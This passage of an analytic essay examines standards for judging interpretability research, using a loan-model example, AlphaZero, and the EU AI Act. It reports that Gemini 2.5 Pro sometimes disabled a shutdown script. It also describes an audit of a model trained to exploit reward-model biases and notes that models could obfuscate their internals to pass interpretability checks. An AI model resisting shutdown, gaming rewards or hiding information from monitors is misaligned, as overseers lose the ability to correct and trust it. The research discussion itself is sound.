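The example supports using simple methods, but it doesn't show that understanding was unimportant. Subtracting the pattern might have made the model behave badly for some other reason, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. Researchers need to know what else the pattern does before they can interpret the 8 per cent result.

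The team's own study of a model that resisted being shut down also depended on understanding, though not of the network's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it had been told that it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added a statement that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. In effect, they had correctly answered a what-if question. The team accepts tests of this kind as proxy tasks, so it objects less to understanding as a criterion than to scores that don't measure understanding.

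### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons. The first is that different hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is scheming against its users, may predict the same behaviour, in which case researchers can only tell them apart by examining its internals. The second is that future systems will probably be very different from today's. A programmer who knows why a fix works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail than one who toggled settings until the program worked.

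Gao argues that this research does have measurable goals. One measure resembles Bills and others' scoring of written descriptions of units, but goes further by replacing the units' real responses with those predicted from the descriptions and checking whether the network still performs well. Another measure tests whether a circuit, a small set of parts that supposedly produces a particular behaviour, is complete. If it is, the behaviour should survive when researchers disable everything outside the circuit.

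By Gao's account, circuits have become much simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen components with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new networks designed to have simple circuits, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well anyone can explain an ordinary network. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

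One reader replied that full understanding must be impossible if it means that a person can answer any question about a network, because a large model contains far more detail about the world than one human can hold. Plenty of time for each question wouldn't solve this, since the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change her answer. The reader suggested that if Gao settles for more robust answers, his programme is no longer so different from the pragmatic one. The impossibility of full understanding is a serious problem for it as a target, but not for Gao's measures, which researchers can still use to track progress even if nobody ever reaches it.

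Potts (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, 2025) is more hopeful. He points out that biologists have not been deterred from studying living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them. He also lists practical benefits, including better language model designs that came from discovering how existing models copy patterns from earlier text. Bau (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025) answers the pragmatists with a story about Venetian glassmaking. He defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful.

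### What counts as progress

By 2026, the disagreement was entrenched enough for *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) to describe the field as split into an ambitious and a pragmatic camp. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They distinguish six research orientations and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They list the question of when such understanding is necessary as an open problem, and false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as a risk.

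Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They consider a finding more actionable if it identifies a precise action and someone has shown that the action works. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording a prompt, as well as with each other. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They don't demand immediate results from everyone, and they agree with Bau that exploratory work is necessary.

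The table applies each standard to the loan network.

| Standard | What would count as progress on the loan network |
|---|---|
| Gao | Descriptions of the units predict their responses so well that engineers can substitute the predictions without changing decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Engineers who use the method find a planted fault that simpler methods miss |
| Orgad and colleagues | The bank removes the ten-year condition without affecting other decisions, and does so better than by retraining |

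All three standards require more than a good match between an explanation and a model. Only Google DeepMind's involves people finding something out, although a program could perform that task too. The engineers could meet Orgad and colleagues' standard by copying a recipe. Orgad and colleagues add a separate criterion for users, that the intended audience can understand the explanation, and stress that an explanation can meet this criterion without being faithful, and vice versa.

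*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if researchers have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever won the comparison rather than what produced understanding. This is a real danger when the task is to change a model's behaviour, because a method can do that without anyone understanding the model. The danger is smaller when the task is to discover something unknown about the model, as in the audit below.

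### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic published a test of whether auditors could find an objective deliberately trained into a language model. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that the second stage had not rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

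Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams discovered the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The researchers later studied eight auditing techniques with people who already knew the objective.

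Unlike most prediction tests, the blind part of this design required the teams to work out for themselves what to look for. The researchers knew the correct answer because they had planted it. Stating one objective that accounts for many odd behaviours is also better evidence of understanding than predicting them one at a time.

The test shows less about which methods helped the winners understand the model. They had access to the training data, and anyone who found documents there about the biases of reward models would be close to the answer without looking inside the network. The fourth team, which failed, had neither the data nor the model's internals. But even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, this team had a one-in-four chance of being the one. A better comparison would give some teams only the internals and others only the data, with several teams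 in each group.

An auditor who has found the model's objective may still not know how the model carries it out. The researchers could test this by asking the auditors who found the objective to predict what the model would do in new situations, or which changes to its training would remove the objective.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Also in 2025, Lisa Schut and others tested whether people could learn from a model that is better than they are. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beats every human player. They searched its internal activity for patterns that represented chess concepts, then kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that did not appear to come from human play.

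Four grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interpretability can transfer knowledge from machines to people.

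The final positions were new, so the players could not succeed by remembering moves. If understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds, their improvement is some evidence that they understood the concepts, even if they could not have put them into words. But there were only four players, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage.

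It is also unclear whether the players came to understand AlphaZero or chess. AlphaZero's moves are usually very good, so a player who gets better at chess will agree with it more often. Hase and Bansal faced the same problem with their film-review classifier. The distinction hardly matters to a player who wants to win games. A researcher could test whether he understands the concept by moving one pawn and asking whether the plan still works and why. She could also include positions in which AlphaZero plays badly, to test whether he understands AlphaZero.

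### When researchers optimise for the score

Once researchers judge methods by a test, they will design methods to do well on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark yet still miss real deception.

Choosing the highest-scoring version of an explanation tends to overstate how good it is, even when the choice is made honestly. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions on 50 people each, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, as Baer and colleagues assumed. Each version's average will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points (17.3/√50), and the highest-scoring version will on average look about 4.6 points better than it is. The team can remove this bias by retesting that version on new people and new items.

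Optimisation can also favour explanations that are too short. Suppose every reader of the one-line surrogate applies it correctly, but of those who read the loan model's full rule, 80 per cent apply it correctly and 20 per cent remember only the ten-year condition. The table uses each rule's scores from the earlier comparison of random and balanced items.

| Explanation | Random applicants | Balanced items |
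|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 94 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Full rule | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 64 = 92.8 per cent | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 = 95 per cent |

A team that tested only random applicants would choose the surrogate, although most readers of the full rule understood the model better.

If people's ratings decide the score, a persuasive explanation can score well by omitting whatever would make readers doubt the model. An explanation can also score well by giving away the answer. If a bank trained a language model to write explanations and rewarded it whenever readers correctly predicted the loan model's decision, the language model might start to open every explanation of a refusal with "Unfortunately". Readers would soon notice, and they would predict decisions more accurately without understanding the lending rules any better.

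Evaluators can keep test items secret so that nobody can tailor explanations to them. They should also replace the items regularly, because a team that submits many versions and sees each score gradually learns what scores well. But secrecy doesn't help if the secret items have the same gap as the public ones. The surrogate would beat the full rule on a thousand secret random applicants, just as it did on public ones.

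Varied tasks address that weakness. An evaluator can include rare cases, ask for predictions after removing the explanations, and have people find a fault or suggest a change. The word "Unfortunately" does not help someone who has to judge a new application without an explanation. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* found that the ranking of methods changed between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a test in one setting would have missed. Variety makes cheating harder, but a team that knows the full list of tasks can still optimise for it, so evaluators should hold back some kinds of task as well as some items.

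Engineers can also optimise the model itself against a test. One reader of Gao's post pointed out that using an interpretability method to correct models creates an incentive for obfuscation. If the bank trained its network until no unit visibly responded to years at one address, the network might spread the same information over many units. It would then pass the test while still making the same decisions.

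### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor its operation. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Commission's original proposal said "fully understand", a standard that probably nobody could meet for a large network.

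These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act does not include a test of understanding. Article 14 sets no tasks or pass mark, and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, but don't have to prove that overseers do understand them. Nobody is required to know how a network computes its outputs, since a person can learn the system's capacities and limitations from its behaviour. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the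 system's role and the main elements of the decision, but includes no way to check whether they have understood it.

However, Article 14 does name abilities that a bank could test. The bank could give its loan officers a mix of ordinary approvals and approvals of long-term residents with enormous debts, and count how many of the second kind they send for review. Officers who had learned only the surrogate would not know why the model had approved these applicants. Some might still flag them because of the debts, so the bank should also ask the officers which other applicants the model is likely to misjudge in the same way.
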